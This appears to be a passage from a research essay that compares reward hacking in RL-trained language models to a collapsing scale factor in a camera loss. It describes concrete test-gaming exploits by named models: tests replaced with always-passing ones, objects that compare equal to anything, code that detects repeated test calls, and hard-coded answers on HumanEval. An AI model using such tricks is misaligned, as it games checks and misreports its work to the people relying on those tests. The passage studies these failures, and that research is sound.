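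The way GRPO compares answers may explain the effect of difficulty. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. If 1 answer in 16 is a successful hack and the rest fail, the hack gets an advantage of about 3.9. If 8 honest answers also succeed, they and the hack each get about 0.9. Hard problems therefore reinforce a hack strongly, while easy ones also reinforce honest answers. Deng and colleagues suggest a similar reason for the early onset they saw when easy problems came first, since the hard ones were then concentrated later in training.

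When every answer in a group is a successful hack, all the advantages are zero, so the reward no longer changes the model. The same is true when every answer is correct. Either state can therefore persist, and which one a run reaches depends on where it starts and on the answers it happens to sample.

### Is a zeroed factor a fair model of reward hacking?

Some exploits closely resemble a collapse. After fine-tuning on a few hacks, Qwen2.5-7B learned to replace the *Countdown-Code* test with one that always passes. The reward then gave no information about the answer, just as the camera loss gives no information about the mismatch when the scale is zero. In *ImpossibleBench*, GPT-5 once created an object that counted as equal to any text, which disabled the comparison in the test. Another *Countdown-Code* model changed the target number to match an expression it could already compute. This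 removed the mismatch without improving the answer, as shrinking the scale does.

These failures also need no hostile intent. Khalifa and colleagues distinguish reward hacking from deliberate deception and write that it requires "only a loophole". Shrinking the camera scale likewise needs only a loophole, so the two-camera model fairly explains why an exploit can be the better solution.

It explains less well how the exploit arises. Each small reduction in the camera scale lowers the loss, so gradient descent can reach zero gradually. But a half-written exploit usually earns no reward, so the model has to produce a working one before training can reinforce it. Roth and colleagues saw something similar without any training. In a series of word games, models often needed several games to discover the hidden solution, but after using it once they almost always used it again.

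Many exploits also depend on detailed information about the grader. In *ImpossibleBench*, o3 passed one contradictory test by writing objects that were unequal until the program had ranked them and equal afterwards. Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote code that counted how often the test called a function and returned a different result on the second call. Such programs have to encode what the test checks and in what order, unlike a parameter that goes to zero, which encodes nothing about the loss it satisfies.

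Hacking can also spread to tasks where the original exploit is useless. After training on *Countdown-Code*, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B hacked in 41% of the solutions that passed the visible tests on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, compared with 4% before any of this training. The models had tampered with the problem or its test in *Countdown-Code*, but on HumanEval they hard-coded answers to the visible tests. The increase is large, but the percentages are approximate because another language model identified the hacks and agreed only moderately to substantially with human judges.

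Jose and Stastny provide the strongest evidence against treating the two failures as equivalent. Their models learned to hack for the same reward with and without an inoculation prompt, but behaved differently in other settings depending on whether the prompt had described hacking as acceptable. The camera loss has no equivalent effect, since its scale follows the same path however the designer describes it.
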